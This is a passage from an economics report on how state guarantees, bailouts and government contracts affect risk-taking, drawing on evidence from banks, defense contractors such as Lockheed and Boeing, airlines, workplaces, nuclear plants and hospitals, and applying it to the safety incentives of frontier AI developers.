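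A 10 percentage point increase in this total was associated with a 0.56 percentage point increase in problem loans, which is large compared with the average of 2.82%. Controlling for bank type reduced the figure to about 0.42. Interest margins were also thinner where protected rivals were larger, as the theory predicts. The study compares banks at a single date, so other differences between countries could explain some of this. The result mostly holds when comparing only banks within the same country, but it then depends heavily on a few countries, such as Finland and the Netherlands.

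The savings bank study fits this theory badly. If the theory were right, the savings banks should have competed less aggressively after losing their guarantee, which should have made their rivals safer. Instead, the other German banks lent more and became riskier. They may have taken on borrowers the savings banks turned away, or suffered more in the recession. Removing protection from one lender can apparently shift some of the risk to other lenders.

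For AI, the theory implies that supporting one developer could make the others less careful. Suppose a state guarantee lets a developer borrow cheaply and cut its prices, and this reduces the continuation value of each of four unprotected rivals from $100 billion to $80 billion. In the safety model, each rival's risk of causing a disaster rises from 2% to 2.5%. Together they add 2 percentage points of risk, which an official who looked only at the protected developer would miss. To offset that increase, the protected developer would have to eliminate its own 2% risk.

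A developer can undercut its rivals without government support. Alphabet, for example, can already use its advertising profits to sell Google's models cheaply. A state guarantee would matter to other developers if it allowed price cuts that private funding would not have covered.

### When protection made banks safer

Gropp, Hakenes and Schnabel found that protection either reduced risk-taking by the protected banks themselves or had no effect on it. By one of their estimates, a bank certain to be rescued held about 4 percentage points less of its assets in risky forms than a bank with no chance of rescue. They think protection made these banks' future business more valuable, so they had more to lose by taking risks. However, protection did make government-owned banks riskier.

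This partly explains why the savings banks became safer when they lost their guarantee, since local governments owned them. Government ownership can't be the whole explanation, because the moral hazard Dam and Koetter found came mainly from cooperative banks, which belong to their customers. Cooperatives and savings banks both lack shareholders who could sell out or push for a higher share price, so perhaps nobody has a strong interest in protecting the bank's long-term value. A frontier developer with private shareholders should be more like the protected private banks.

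But American banks with shareholders also took more risk after regulators approved them for government aid in 2008. This fits poorly with Levy Yeyati and Cordella's "value effect", because the 2008 program responded to a shock to the whole economy. But officials improvised the program, whereas the theory requires them to commit in advance. Duchin and Sosyura also found that approved banks moved mainly into assets that would do badly in a general downturn. If a government rescues companies only in downturns, they have a reason to choose risks that go wrong in downturns. An AI developer could take such a risk by borrowing heavily to build data centers whose value depended on the whole industry continuing to grow.

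What the aid signalled about a bank probably also affected how much risk it took. Duchin and Sosyura contrast their results with research by Berger and colleagues on Germany, where regulators forced the weakest 7% of banks to accept new capital. Those banks generally took less risk afterwards. In the United States, approval was public and signalled to investors that a bank was sound or important enough to save, while the German measures were confidential and put the bank under close supervision. The German capital had little effect during crises, when many banks are weak and a regulator is less likely to close any one of them.

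An explicit promise can be safer than a vague one if it has a clear limit. Gropp, Hakenes and Schnabel cite a finding by Gropp and Vesala that formal deposit insurance reduced risk, possibly because it made clear that other lenders would not be paid. By the same reasoning, a government that promised to keep a failed developer's models running for hospitals might persuade the developer's lenders that they would get nothing.

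Across these studies, protection increased risk most clearly when it covered a bank's lenders regardless of what the bank did, or when approval for help signaled that more would follow. It reduced risk or left it unchanged when private owners had a valuable business to protect, or when help came with close supervision.

### Whether lenders believed the reforms after 2008

Before 2008, lenders competed to finance the largest firms at very low interest rates because they seemed to believe that the government would not let these firms fail, according to the Stanford economist Darrell Duffie. He thinks they were right that a failure would cause enormous damage. The US government then let the investment bank Lehman Brothers go bankrupt in September 2008, partly to show lenders that they could lose money. *Bank Rescues and Bailout Expectations*, a study of how markets reacted, concludes that the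 turmoil and the rescues that followed made investors believe more strongly in state support than before. Governments spent years after the crisis trying to convince lenders that they would not save large banks again.

Laws passed later gave officials ways to close a large bank and impose losses on its lenders. *The Decline of Too Big to Fail* (Berndt, Duffie and Zhu, 2025) finds that the largest US banks paid about 170% more to borrow from professional investors after the crisis than before it, adjusting for changes in the banks' insolvency risk. The Australian National University, where two of the researchers work, reports that the estimated chance that the government would not rescue such a bank if it became insolvent more than doubled.

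The interest rate a bank pays can reveal how likely its lenders think a state rescue is. Suppose a bank has a 1% chance of becoming insolvent within a year, and its lenders would then lose 60% of their money unless the state stepped in. If they think a rescue is 80% likely, they expect to lose an average of 0.12% a year and will charge at least that much extra. If they think a rescue is only 46% likely, the expected loss rises to 0.32%, about 170% more, even though the bank is no more likely to fail.

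So a government can make lenders doubt that it will rescue a bank, even after it rescued many in a crisis. The lenders' behavior is better evidence than Hungarian officials' announcements, because the lenders were risking their own money. But bank managers may have kept expecting help after lenders stopped. *Reconsidering Too Big to Fail*, a review of the American reforms by the think tank American Action Forum, also concludes that the reforms reduced the belief in rescues without ending it.

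Governments intervened again in 2023, the year after Berndt, Duffie and Zhu's data end. In March US regulators guaranteed every deposit at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank, although the normal limit was $250,000 per depositor. Neither was among the giant banks the researchers had studied. Shareholders in both banks lost their investments, and regulators removed the senior managers. A few days later the Swiss government arranged for UBS to take over its rival Credit Suisse, backed by public guarantees, instead of using the plan it had prepared for winding the bank down. Credit Suisse's shareholders received a small fraction of their shares' former value, and the Swiss regulator ordered the bank to write off about 16 billion francs of bonds.

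These rescues were hard on owners and some lenders but generous to depositors. Owners and managers had little reason to welcome a rescue, but a company with a large balance at a medium-sized American bank could reasonably conclude that it no longer needed to check whether the bank was sound. As in the first example, cheap money from people who have stopped checking can encourage risk even if the owners expect to lose everything in a rescue.

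### How far the evidence applies to AI developers

Banks are unusually likely to be rescued because they can fail within days. Silicon Valley Bank's customers tried to withdraw $42 billion in one day, and officials had a weekend to decide what to do. An AI developer gets more of its money from shareholders and long-term lenders, who can't demand it back overnight. It can still run short of money if investors stop funding it, but officials would usually have longer to find a buyer or let it close.

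A bank also owes money to other banks and lends to companies that need the credit, so its losses spread to them. A developer's failure could hurt the lenders and suppliers who had paid for its data centers, but its customers would mostly lose a service, which a rival might replace. Both differences suggest that a developer has less reason than a large bank to expect a rescue.

The rest of the bank evidence applies fairly well to AI developers' risky borrowing. A lender to a data center will lose money if nobody wants the computing power, and will charge for that risk unless the state covers it. Researchers could test whether a developer's bonds paid too little interest for its risk of insolvency, much as Berndt, Duffie and Zhu did for banks.

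A developer's borrowing costs would provide little information about disasters, because lenders, like shareholders, can lose no more than they put in, however much damage a model does. If the developer can still pay its debts, lenders lose nothing. A reckless developer could therefore borrow at a low interest rate even if every lender was sure that the state would never help.

A guarantee for lenders might change safety spending less than it changes borrowing, because lenders put little pressure on developers over safety. How careful a developer is depends more on what its owners and managers would lose. In the most relevant evidence from banks, fines, and perhaps action against managers, reduced moral hazard where warnings didn't.

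Bank supervisors can base penalties for risky lending on decades of records showing which kinds of loan go bad. There is no comparable record of AI disasters, so a regulator that wanted to punish a careless developer would have to judge its tests and procedures before anyone knew whether they worked.

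## Evidence from defense contractors

Defense contractors are the closest comparison for an AI developer that sells to the state, because governments support them mainly by buying from them. Governments supported banks and state-owned firms mainly with loans, guarantees and grants. Most large American defense contractors have private shareholders, and for many weapons the Pentagon can choose between only two or three contractors.

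### Who pays when costs overrun

Suppose the Pentagon and a company expect a radar to cost $100 million to build, and agree that the company should earn $8 million for the work. Under a cost-plus contract, the Pentagon repays the company's allowed costs, whatever they are, and adds the $8 million as a fee. Under a fixed-price contract, the Pentagon pays $108 million regardless of what the radar costs to build.

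| Actual cost | Cost-plus: government pays | Cost-plus: company earns | Fixed price: government pays | Fixed price: company earns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $90 million | $98 million | $8 million | $108 million | $18 million |
| $100 million | $108 million | $8 million | $108 million | $8 million |
| $130 million | $138 million | $8 million | $108 million | A loss of $22 million |

The government pays the whole $30 million overrun under the cost-plus contract, while the company pays it under the fixed-price one. US law forbids agencies from setting the fee as a percentage of actual costs, because the company would then earn more by overspending. A cost-plus contract softens the budget constraint for one project, not for the whole company, since the government doesn't have to pay the company's other debts and can still cancel the radar.

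Thomas Jones, who ran the aircraft maker Northrop, defended fixed prices at hearings published as the Joint Committee on Defense Production's *Defense Industrial Base* (1977). Northrop had delivered all 1,189 of its T-38 training jets on time and within the contract cost. It had also cut the price of its F-5A fighter by 15% over six years while prices generally rose by 25%. Jones thought fixed prices suited only weapons that the Pentagon understood well enough to specify, and that it should pay for research and prototypes in other ways. He chose these examples from his own company, and both aircraft were fairly simple.

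A fixed price can also soften after the company has signed. Jacques Gansler, a former Pentagon official, told the same committee that contractors recovered money through constant changes to their programs. Suppose a company bids $95 million for the radar, knowing that it will cost $100 million. After it wins, the Pentagon asks for a longer range. No other company can easily do the work, so the contractor charges $25 million for a change that costs it $12 million. After covering its $5 million loss on the original work, it has the $8 million profit it wanted. A fixed price therefore constrains a contractor only to the extent that the buyer is willing to refuse changes or buy them from another company.

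### Orders for factories running out of work

James Kurth, a political scientist at Swarthmore College, told the Joint Committee on Defense Production that the Pentagon tended to order a new weapon when a factory was about to run out of work. He called this the "follow-on imperative". He divided the largest aerospace companies into nine production lines and listed when each started and finished its major projects between 1960 and 1977. A line usually began a new project within about a year of finishing the old one, and the new product usually resembled the old. Lockheed's missile division, for example, went from the Polaris submarine missile to Poseidon and then Trident, and its Georgia factory from the C-141 transport plane to the larger C-5A.

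Kurth counted 15 of 17 major contracts that fitted this pattern. If contractors come to expect it, their budget constraints soften, because they can overspend on one aircraft and still rely on an order for the next.

The count is weaker evidence than it looks. A few of the 15 were upgrades, such as changes to Lockheed's own transport planes, which Lockheed would probably have won anyway. Kurth also counted the B-1 bomber as a follow-on to the B-70, although Rockwell had stopped work on the B-70 six years before it began the B-1. And a company that has just built a good missile has an advantage in competing for the next one.

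Kurth replied to that last objection that senior officials had overruled the boards that judged the bids' technical merit. The boards preferred Boeing for the F-111 fighter-bomber, which went to General Dynamics, and for the C-5A, which went to Lockheed. They preferred Martin for the Apollo spacecraft, which went to North American. Kurth knew of only these three cases because the government kept the other boards' choices secret, so outsiders could not tell how often officials overruled them. Officials may also have chosen Lockheed for its price rather than its need for work, since its bid for the C-5A was the lowest.

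Gansler accepted that the pattern existed but thought such companies won because they were "lean and hungry". In his view, a company with an emptying factory puts its best engineers on the next bid and offers a very low price, while a busy rival does neither. He pointed to a recent Navy helicopter contract that Boeing's Vertol division badly needed. The Pentagon ordered the roughly 300 aircraft from a competitor that was already going to build more than 1,000 and so should have been able to build them more cheaply. Kurth agreed that hunger explained some awards.

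The two explanations differ on whether the budget constraint is soft. A company that wins by cutting its price because it needs the contract faces a hard constraint when it bids. The constraint is soft if the company bids below cost because it expects the Pentagon to make up the difference later, but the two bids look identical when submitted.

Events after 1977 are a better test, because Kurth could not have fitted his theory to them. He had named four production lines that were about to run out of work. President Reagan revived Rockwell's canceled B-1 in 1981. Boeing won a large cruise missile contract in 1980, and Lockheed's Georgia factory got an order for 50 more C-5s in 1982, although the Air Force had just chosen a McDonnell Douglas design as its next transport plane. Vought never again won an order for a new aircraft as the main contractor. Three of the four outcomes fit the theory,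 but US military spending was rising so fast in the early 1980s that most contractors would have found work anyway.

Kurth (1984), in *Why We Buy The Weapons We Do*, added a "bail-out imperative", by which the government orders weapons to save a company in trouble. But he concluded that neither idea worked as a general theory. For instance, the decision to put several warheads on each missile seemed to have more to do with strategy and rivalry within the bureaucracy.

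When military budgets fell after the Cold War, the government let much of the defense industry disappear. OODA Loop's *Department of Defense Acknowledges that Contractor Consolidation has Created a National Security Risk* (2022) reports that the number of main aerospace and defense contractors fell from 51 to 5. Many people trace this decline to a 1993 dinner, later nicknamed the "Last Supper", at which a senior Pentagon official urged executives to merge their companies. *The Myths of the Last Supper* (2025) disputes that Pentagon policy caused the mergers and gives more weight to other trends and decisions.

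Whatever the cause, most companies that disappeared in this way were sold. McDonnell Douglas agreed to merge with Boeing in 1996, weeks after it was eliminated from the competition for the next main fighter, and its shareholders received Boeing shares. The Pentagon seems to have cared more about keeping factories and designers than about keeping companies independent. Owners have less to fear from failure if they expect a sale on good terms rather than bankruptcy, even if nobody rescues the company itself.

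### Lockheed's loan guarantee

The 1965 order for the C-5A filled Lockheed's Georgia factory, but it helped bring the company close to bankruptcy six years later. Lockheed had agreed to prices before it had designed most of the aircraft, and costs then rose far above them. The company was also in dispute with the Pentagon over several other contracts. In early 1971 it accepted a fixed loss of $200 million on the C-5A, and the Pentagon agreed to repay its costs beyond that. The government softened Lockheed's budget constraint by turning a fixed-price contract into something close to a cost-plus one because the company was in trouble.

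Lockheed's other problem was commercial. It had returned to the airliner business with the L-1011 TriStar, whose only engine came from Rolls-Royce. The engine cost much more to develop than expected by Rolls-Royce, which went bankrupt in February 1971. Lockheed had already spent heavily on the aircraft, and its banks would not lend it more without government backing.

The Nixon administration asked Congress to guarantee $250 million in loans to Lockheed. TIME's *The Lockheed Bailout Battle* describes officials phoning sympathetic bankers and industrialists, who then phoned their representatives, while machinists and scientists bought newspaper advertisements. The Senate approved the guarantee by one vote.

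Under the *Emergency Loan Guarantee Act* (1971), a board of three senior financial officials could guarantee a loan only if a company's failure would seriously harm the economy or employment in the country or a region. The company had to be unable to borrow elsewhere on reasonable terms and likely to repay. The act also set these conditions:

- The company paid a fee that reflected the government's risk.
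- It could not pay dividends on its common stock while it owed money under the guarantee, unless the board agreed.
- It had to replace managers if the board blamed its trouble on their imprudence.
- The government's claim on the pledged assets came before the banks' claims.
- The board could inspect the company's books and block sales of its assets.

Lockheed needed more help than it had predicted. In August 1971 it expected its guaranteed borrowing to peak at $150 million. By February 1973 its forecast was $210 million. That December, according to GAO, Congress's auditing agency, Lockheed said it might need the full $250 million allowed by law and be unable to repay it before the end of 1977. The legal limit did keep Lockheed's guaranteed borrowing from rising indefinitely.

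Elmer Staats, the head of GAO, reported in *Implementation of the Emergency Loan Guarantee Act* (Staats 1978) that Lockheed's borrowing under the guarantee peaked at $245 million in September 1974. The guarantee ended in October 1977, when 24 banks gave the company an ordinary credit line. The government never had to pay the lenders and earned $30.5 million after expenses.

That was a profit only because Lockheed didn't default. If the government had stood to lose the full $245 million, a 12% chance of failure would have made the guarantee a bad bet. Lockheed had pledged assets, which lowered the possible loss, but GAO's *Implementation of Emergency Loan Guarantee Act* (1977) reports that they were worth $178.7 million in 1975, much less than the peak borrowing. GAO's *Guidelines For Rescuing Large Failing Firms And Municipalities* (1984) concludes that a failing company can't afford a fee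 that fully covers the risk, and suggests that the government also take the right to buy shares cheaply, as it did when it rescued the carmaker Chrysler.

The rescue did not make the TriStar a success. Lockheed built only 250, too few to recover the development costs, and ended production in the early 1980s. The airliner resembles Dewatripont and Maskin's slow project, which was not worth starting but is worth finishing once the initial funding has been spent.

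The conditions protected the government's money better than they controlled the company's conduct. Lockheed's top managers kept their jobs in 1971. While the guarantee was in force, the company bribed foreign officials, including some in Japan to sell the TriStar. Members of Congress asked GAO to look into the payments in 1975, and the chairman and president resigned the next year. Lockheed had a strong reason to sell the TriStar by any means because it depended on those sales to repay its loans, and the government had less reason to ask how the sales were made because it watched mainly for repayment.

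It is hard to show that Lockheed was counting on a rescue when it took the risks. The guarantee required a new law and nearly failed, so before 1971 a sensible manager would have put the probability of a rescue well below 1, though the next large company could put it higher. Chaney and Thakor's *Incentive effects of benevolent intervention* models companies that know a guarantee may be available and finds that they can respond by choosing riskier investments and borrowing more. During the review of GAO's guidelines, the Commerce Department worried that publishing them would encourage companies to ask for aid, while GAO thought the conditions attached to aid might deter them.

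### How government customers change companies

Most contractors never need a rescue, and economists have studied how government orders affect them in ordinary business. Goldman (2020), in *Government as Customer of Last Resort*, used the 2008–2009 financial crisis as a natural experiment to compare federal contractors with similar companies. By 2009 the contractors had a 15% higher market value, spent 18% more on equipment and buildings, and received 26% more bank credit. Companies near the contractors also benefited.

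This result can arise without a soft budget constraint, because government orders are steadier than private ones in a slump and so insure a company against bad luck. In the safety model, a 15% rise in the continuation value reduces the probability of disaster from 2% to about 1.7%, if a disaster would also end the contracts. A 13% chance of rescue would cancel this reduction.

*Mini West Virginias* (Cohen, Coval and Malloy, 2014) found that, among companies required to list a government body as a major customer, those with more government sales invested less in equipment and research, and their sales grew more slowly afterwards. The largest customers tend to buy from companies that differ from the rest in many ways, so the paper used bid protests, in which a losing bidder challenges an award. A protest can change who gets a contract for reasons that have little to do with either company's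 prospects, such as an agency's procedural mistake.

The contractors Goldman studied invested more than similar companies and those Cohen studied invested less, but both findings can be true. For example, a contractor might invest $90 million every year while a private competitor invests $110 million in a normal year and $75 million in a slump. The contractor would invest 20% more than its competitor in the slump, but 11% less over three normal years and one slump. Steady government revenue may protect a company in bad years and reduce its need to look for new customers in good ones.

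Di Giovanni, García-Santana and colleagues find in *Buy Big or Buy Small?* that public contracts in Spain make it easier for companies to borrow and have lasting positive effects on their growth. Spanish lenders seem to treat a public contract as better security than a private sale. This should matter most to small companies that banks would otherwise turn down. The leading AI developers can already raise billions privately, so the American finding about complacency is probably more relevant to them. However, none of them depends on the government nearly as much as the companies that Cohen and colleagues studied.

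Managers at a company that depends heavily on government revenue may also have different priorities. *The Jetmakers*, a history of American aerospace, argues that survival mattered more to aerospace companies than profit. They moved their best engineers from bid to bid instead of having them see a design through to production, and they controlled costs poorly.

### What mergers did to contracts and costs

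The mergers of the 1990s let economists measure what happens when a government has fewer suppliers. The five largest private contractors' share of Pentagon contract spending rose from 21.7% in 1990 to 31.3% in 2000. In *The impact of industry consolidation on government procurement*, Carril and Duggan (2020) studied four large mergers using 4.3 million contract records from 1985 to 2001, sorted into 97 product markets.

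Carril and Duggan used the fact that a merger affects some markets more than others. Before Lockheed and Martin Marietta merged in 1995, Martin Marietta had 20.68% of the market for guns and similar weapons and Lockheed had 0.02%, so the merger barely changed that market. In guided missiles, Lockheed had 21.62% and Martin Marietta had 4.86%, so the merger removed a real competitor. Carril and Duggan predicted how much each merger would concentrate each market, then compared outcomes in markets with large and small predicted changes.

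For a merger of two companies with 10% of a market each, they estimate that:

- the share of spending without competition, or with only one bidder, rose by 6.8 percentage points from an average of 42%;
- the share of spending under cost-plus contracts rose by 5.1 points from an average of 15.1%.

The Pentagon thus took on more of the risk of cost overruns as the number of suppliers fell. As a check, Carril and Duggan looked at a merger between Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman that the Justice Department blocked in 1998. The markets it would have affected did not show the same changes, so the results are unlikely to reflect a trend that prompted companies to merge.

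Yet Carril and Duggan found no sign that costs rose. Total spending fell, if anything, in the markets that became more concentrated. In a separate comparison of 194 major weapons programs, a merger raised a program's estimated cost by 1% to 2%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The contract records don't include quantities, so lower spending could mean fewer purchases rather than lower prices. In the weapons comparison, the mergers might have let rivals charge more too, which would hide an increase at the merged firms. Carril and Duggan think costs stayed down because the government was the main or only customer, so a contractor that overcharged it would have nowhere else to sell.

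A more pessimistic argument, published in War on the Rocks, is that a single contractor in charge of a whole program can dictate its price and schedule. The averages in Carril and Duggan's data don't rule this out for individual programs. They suggest that having few suppliers first weakens contract terms, and that whether costs then rise depends on how much the government and the contractor need each other.

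### When a supplier is too important to exclude

Agencies can respond to serious misconduct by suspending or debarring a company, which normally stops it from winning new federal contracts but lets existing ones continue. A suspension usually lasts until an investigation or court case ends, and a debarment generally lasts up to three years. The rules allow officials to exclude a company only to protect the government, not to punish it, so a company can often avoid exclusion by dismissing those responsible and improving its controls. An agency can also award a new contract to an excluded company if it has a compelling reason.

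Critics argue that the largest suppliers have little to fear from these rules. Suppose excluding a missile maker would cost the Pentagon $2 billion in delays and save it $100 million in future fraud. Once the misconduct has happened, the Pentagon is better off continuing to buy, and the missile maker knows this. *The Jetmakers* similarly argues that the government avoided pushing prices as low as it could, partly because a bankrupt aerospace company would have been impossible to replace.

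Boeing's history shows how much the government's ability to penalize a contractor depends on having another supplier. In 2003 the Air Force found that Boeing had obtained thousands of pages of Lockheed Martin's documents while the two were competing to launch military satellites. The Air Force suspended three Boeing units for 20 months and took away seven launches worth about $1 billion. It could do so because Lockheed Martin had a suitable rocket. The two companies combined their launch businesses in 2006. From then until SpaceX qualified for military launches in 2015, the Air Force could not have repeated the penalty without grounding most of its own satellites.

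### Boeing after the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, flight-control software reacted to a faulty sensor by repeatedly pushing the nose down. Prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States by misleading the regulators who assessed the aircraft. In January 2021, the prosecutors agreed to postpone the case in return for promises to improve and $2.5 billion, most of it compensation to airlines.

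In January 2024 a panel blew out of another 737 MAX in flight. The Justice Department decided that Boeing had broken the agreement, and the company agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the terms. In May 2025 the department agreed to drop the case in return for Boeing paying or investing $1.1 billion, including more money for the victims' families and $455 million for safety and compliance. The judge dismissed the charge that November, writing that he did not think dismissal served the public interest but that he lacked the power to refuse it.

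The Pentagon did not suspend or debar Boeing. In March 2025, three months before the trial was due to start, the Air Force chose the company to develop its next fighter, the F-47, under a contract reportedly worth more than $20 billion.

This doesn't prove that the government rescued Boeing, because a different part of the company builds fighters and the Air Force may have preferred the design. But Boeing's managers could reasonably have believed, before and after the crashes, that careless work on airliners would not lose them military orders. Since the defense business would survive a disaster, it gave Boeing little extra reason to make the 737 MAX safe.

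Military work also offset part of Boeing's initial losses. In 2019 the defense unit made an operating profit of $2.6 billion, while the airliner business lost $6.7 billion. Boeing's owners and managers still suffered. The board dismissed the chief executive that year, and airlines and passengers cost the company far more than the criminal penalties did.

When the pandemic cut air travel in 2020, Congress set aside $17 billion in loans for companies important to national security, and Boeing was the most obvious candidate. Boeing's chief executive objected to giving the government a stake in the company, and Boeing borrowed $25 billion from private investors instead. The loan conditions seem to have deterred Boeing, an effect GAO had expected in 1984. However, Boeing still had some public help, because the Federal Reserve had just promised to support the corporate bond market.

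The government was much tougher about costs under fixed-price contracts. In 2011 Boeing won a contract to develop the KC-46 refueling aircraft, with the Air Force paying at most $4.9 billion. By the end of 2024 Boeing had lost more than $7 billion on the program. It also lost money on other fixed-price projects, including a spacecraft for NASA and two new presidential aircraft, and its defense unit lost about $10.7 billion between 2022 and 2024. Boeing's managers have since said they will avoid such contracts for new designs.

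Boeing therefore faced a fairly hard budget constraint for overruns on these projects, but its position as a supplier was secure even after a disaster. That combination is bad for safety because such a company pays for its engineering mistakes on military projects but keeps its military customer after harming people elsewhere.

### How far the comparison holds for AI

Only a handful of companies can train a frontier AI model. Missile production is similarly concentrated. OODA Loop reports that three sources provide 90% of the Pentagon's missiles. If two frontier AI developers merged, Carril and Duggan's results suggest that agencies would hold fewer real competitions for contracts and bear more of the risk of cost overruns.

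Kurth could check only three decisions because the government hid the rest, and outsiders would have the same difficulty judging why an agency kept an AI supplier. If a model failed on a classified network, private customers and insurers might never find out, so they could not put pressure on the developer.

AI developers differ from defense contractors most in their commercial sales. When the Pentagon stops ordering a fighter, the factory empties and the engineers leave. A developer's data centers can keep serving private customers after a government contract ends, so officials have little reason to place an order just to keep them busy. But commercial sales don't rule out a rescue. Lockheed got into trouble partly because of an airliner that the Pentagon wasn't buying, and General Dynamics had earlier become dependent on the F-111 order after losing money on its own airliner. SpaceX could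 be in a similar position if losses on xAI threatened its rocket business.

Large private sales also take away the government's power over prices. Carril and Duggan's reassuring result about costs depends on the seller having no other customers. But a developer that earns 99% of its revenue elsewhere can refuse a federal agency's terms, so the agency has to rely on competition between developers to keep prices down.

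An agency can replace an AI model more easily than the Air Force can replace Boeing's KC-46 tanker, which would take many years and a new factory. The agency can test a second model alongside the first within weeks, though moving classified work takes longer and switching costs can still be high. The government's order to stop using Anthropic's models also shows that officials are willing to exclude a leading developer, which makes AI suppliers look easier to drop than Boeing.

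## Whether financial pressure makes companies safer

The concern about soft budget constraints assumes that companies take more care when they could fail. The bank studies mostly measured financial risk and the contractor studies measured investment and costs, so neither can show whether a company with more to lose hurts fewer people. Economists have compared the finances of airlines, factories, nuclear plants and hospitals with their records of accidents or deaths.

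### Accidents at companies short of money

*Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) compared the profits of 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986 with their accidents in the following year. An airline whose operating margin was 7.6 percentage points higher had 7.4% fewer accidents on average. At the accident rates of the early 1980s, that is a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 per million departures. The estimate controls for flight length, foreign routes, Alaskan conditions and the general improvement in safety over time.

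Bad managers might both lose money and neglect maintenance, so unprofitable airlines could have more accidents even if financial losses didn't cause them. Rose therefore compared each airline's good financial years with its own bad ones. The effect had been only borderline statistically significant before this adjustment, because accidents are so rare, but it became larger and clearer afterward.

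The link between finances and safety was strongest among small airlines, and Rose found no clear effect among the six largest. Large airlines may find it easier to borrow in a bad year, or the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) may watch them more closely. The leading AI developers can also raise large sums, but no regulator inspects them as closely as the FAA inspects an airline.

A later study of 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007, by Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University, found a different pattern. According to the university, airlines were safest when their finances were either much better or much worse than in the recent past. Airlines close to their profit targets had more accidents, perhaps because managers trimmed small safety costs to reach the target. If so, a company can neglect safety without being near bankruptcy.

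Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, used injury records from 25,380 workplaces belonging to 2,251 US companies between 2002 and 2009. Among workplaces that appeared in the records more than once, the injury rate rose 5.6% after the parent company's ratio of debt to assets rose by 22 percentage points. Injuries serious enough to keep someone off work rose 6.5%.

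Debt is an imperfect test, because the heavy machinery that injures workers is also good security for a loan. Cohn and Wardlaw therefore studied three events that changed companies' cash for reasons unrelated to safety:

- In 2004 Congress let companies bring home foreign profits at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%.
- In 2007 credit markets froze, which hurt companies whose debts happened to fall due soon afterwards.
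- Between 2002 and 2008 the oil price rose from about $25 to over $130 a barrel, so oil companies had more to spend at their workplaces that produced no oil.

Across the three tests, injuries fell when companies gained cash and rose when they lost it. By these estimates, extra cash flow equal to about 15% of a company's assets would reduce injuries by 8% to 12%. The tests have different weaknesses. In the credit freeze test, injury trends at the two groups of workplaces differed before the freeze, and the oil test relies on only 19 oil companies. But for the overall finding to be wrong, all three tests would have to be wrong in the same direction.

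By these estimates, extra cash worth 1% of a company's assets would reduce injuries by less than 1%, so a government contract would have to be large to reduce them much.

Pollution follows a similar pattern. In *Firm-Level Financial Resources and Environmental Spills*, Cohn and Deryugina (2018) matched US public companies to reports of spills from 1990 to 2012. The link they found was weak: a typical increase in cash flow, equal to 62% of a company's assets in this sample, was followed by about 3% fewer spills the next year. The tax holiday and the credit freeze gave larger but less precise estimates, and the tax result was no longer statistically significant when Cohn and Deryugina compared only companies in the same industry.

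Spills from workers' mistakes rose in the same year that cash ran short, and spills from broken equipment rose a year later. This timing makes it more convincing that companies short of cash cut supervision and maintenance, because less supervision would lead to mistakes quickly, while neglected machinery takes time to fail.

### When the cuts are a gamble

These companies may have cut safety spending because they could not afford it, or because they were close to failure and their lenders or others would bear most of the loss. Both motives probably exist. Cohn and Wardlaw found that companies with higher injury rates were later worth less, so many of the cuts seem to have hurt owners too. That fits a shortage of cash better than a decision to take risks because others would bear the losses.

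Companies may be more likely to gamble when they are near bankruptcy. *Pollution-Shifting vs. Downscaling* finds that companies' wells were most likely to pollute just before the companies filed for bankruptcy protection, and much less likely to afterwards. Cohn and Wardlaw cite research by Dionne and colleagues that linked debt to accidents only at airlines that owed more than they owned.

Market discipline can make a company less safe. When a company breaks the terms of a loan, its lenders gain more control over it. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) finds that more workers are injured after this happens and attributes the increase to pressure from lenders to cut costs. Lenders want to be repaid and don't pay for the injuries.

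Plentiful money doesn't always make companies safer either. Cohn and Deryugina found more spills at companies whose sales were growing quickly. Charles, Johnson and colleagues (*Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, 2022) found that US mines had more injuries and broke more safety rules when metal prices rose, because the output lost by stopping work to prevent an accident was worth more. Extra cash reduced injuries when it came without a rise in the value of the mines' output. A government contract that pays an AI developer a fixed sum is like that extra cash, while one that pays a bonus for early delivery is more like a high metal price, because stopping work to fix a safety problem could lose the developer the bonus.

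### Nuclear plants sold into competitive markets

*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) studies a change that exposed companies to more financial pressure without leaving them short of money. Around 2000, US utilities sold about half of the country's nuclear reactors to independent power producers. The utilities had charged regulated prices that covered their costs, much as a cost-plus contract would. The new owners sold electricity at market prices and lost income whenever a reactor stood idle. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety.

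Hausman compared the sold reactors with those that utilities kept, before and after the sales. The sold reactors had fewer fires, fewer serious enforcement actions and fewer unplanned power changes (a sign of malfunction), and their workers received less radiation. The new owners did not achieve this by running the reactors less. Davis and Wolfram (2011), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, found that deregulation and mergers came with a 10% increase in operating efficiency, mainly because outages became rarer and shorter.

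Suppose a reactor earns $1 million a day above its running costs, and a fault would shut it for 30 days. New pumps costing $5 million would lower the chance of that fault from 30% to 10%. An owner selling at market prices would buy the pumps, because they reduce its expected loss by $6 million. A utility that can recover the loss from its customers has no financial reason to buy them.

Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, reworked Hausman's analysis of unplanned shutdowns after correcting what they considered errors in data and method. The estimated improvement became much smaller, and was statistically insignificant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman published a reply. The evidence that competition made reactors safer is therefore weak, but neither study found that it made them more dangerous.

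Neither study could measure the risk of a meltdown. Hausman assumes that this risk rises and falls with the number of smaller events, and warns that the result depends on a regulator strong enough to close an unsafe plant. The result might also not hold for a plant about to close permanently, whose owner has no future profits to protect.

### Hospitals that expected a rescue

The hospital studies are the only ones here that try to measure soft budget constraints. In *The Effect of Soft Budget Constraints on Access and Quality*, Shen and Eggleston (2009) estimated how much US hospitals could expect to be bailed out rather than closed. They reasoned that a hospital expecting a bailout would control its costs less aggressively, which could help or harm patients. It might keep nurses whom a hospital with tighter cost control would lay off, but it would also have less reason to look for better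 treatments.

Hospitals with softer budget constraints were less likely to close "safety net" services, which mainly serve people who can't pay, and fewer of their elderly heart attack patients seem to have died. In an earlier version of the paper, Shen and Eggleston conclude that the benefit to patients of less cost-cutting outweighed the loss from slower improvement.

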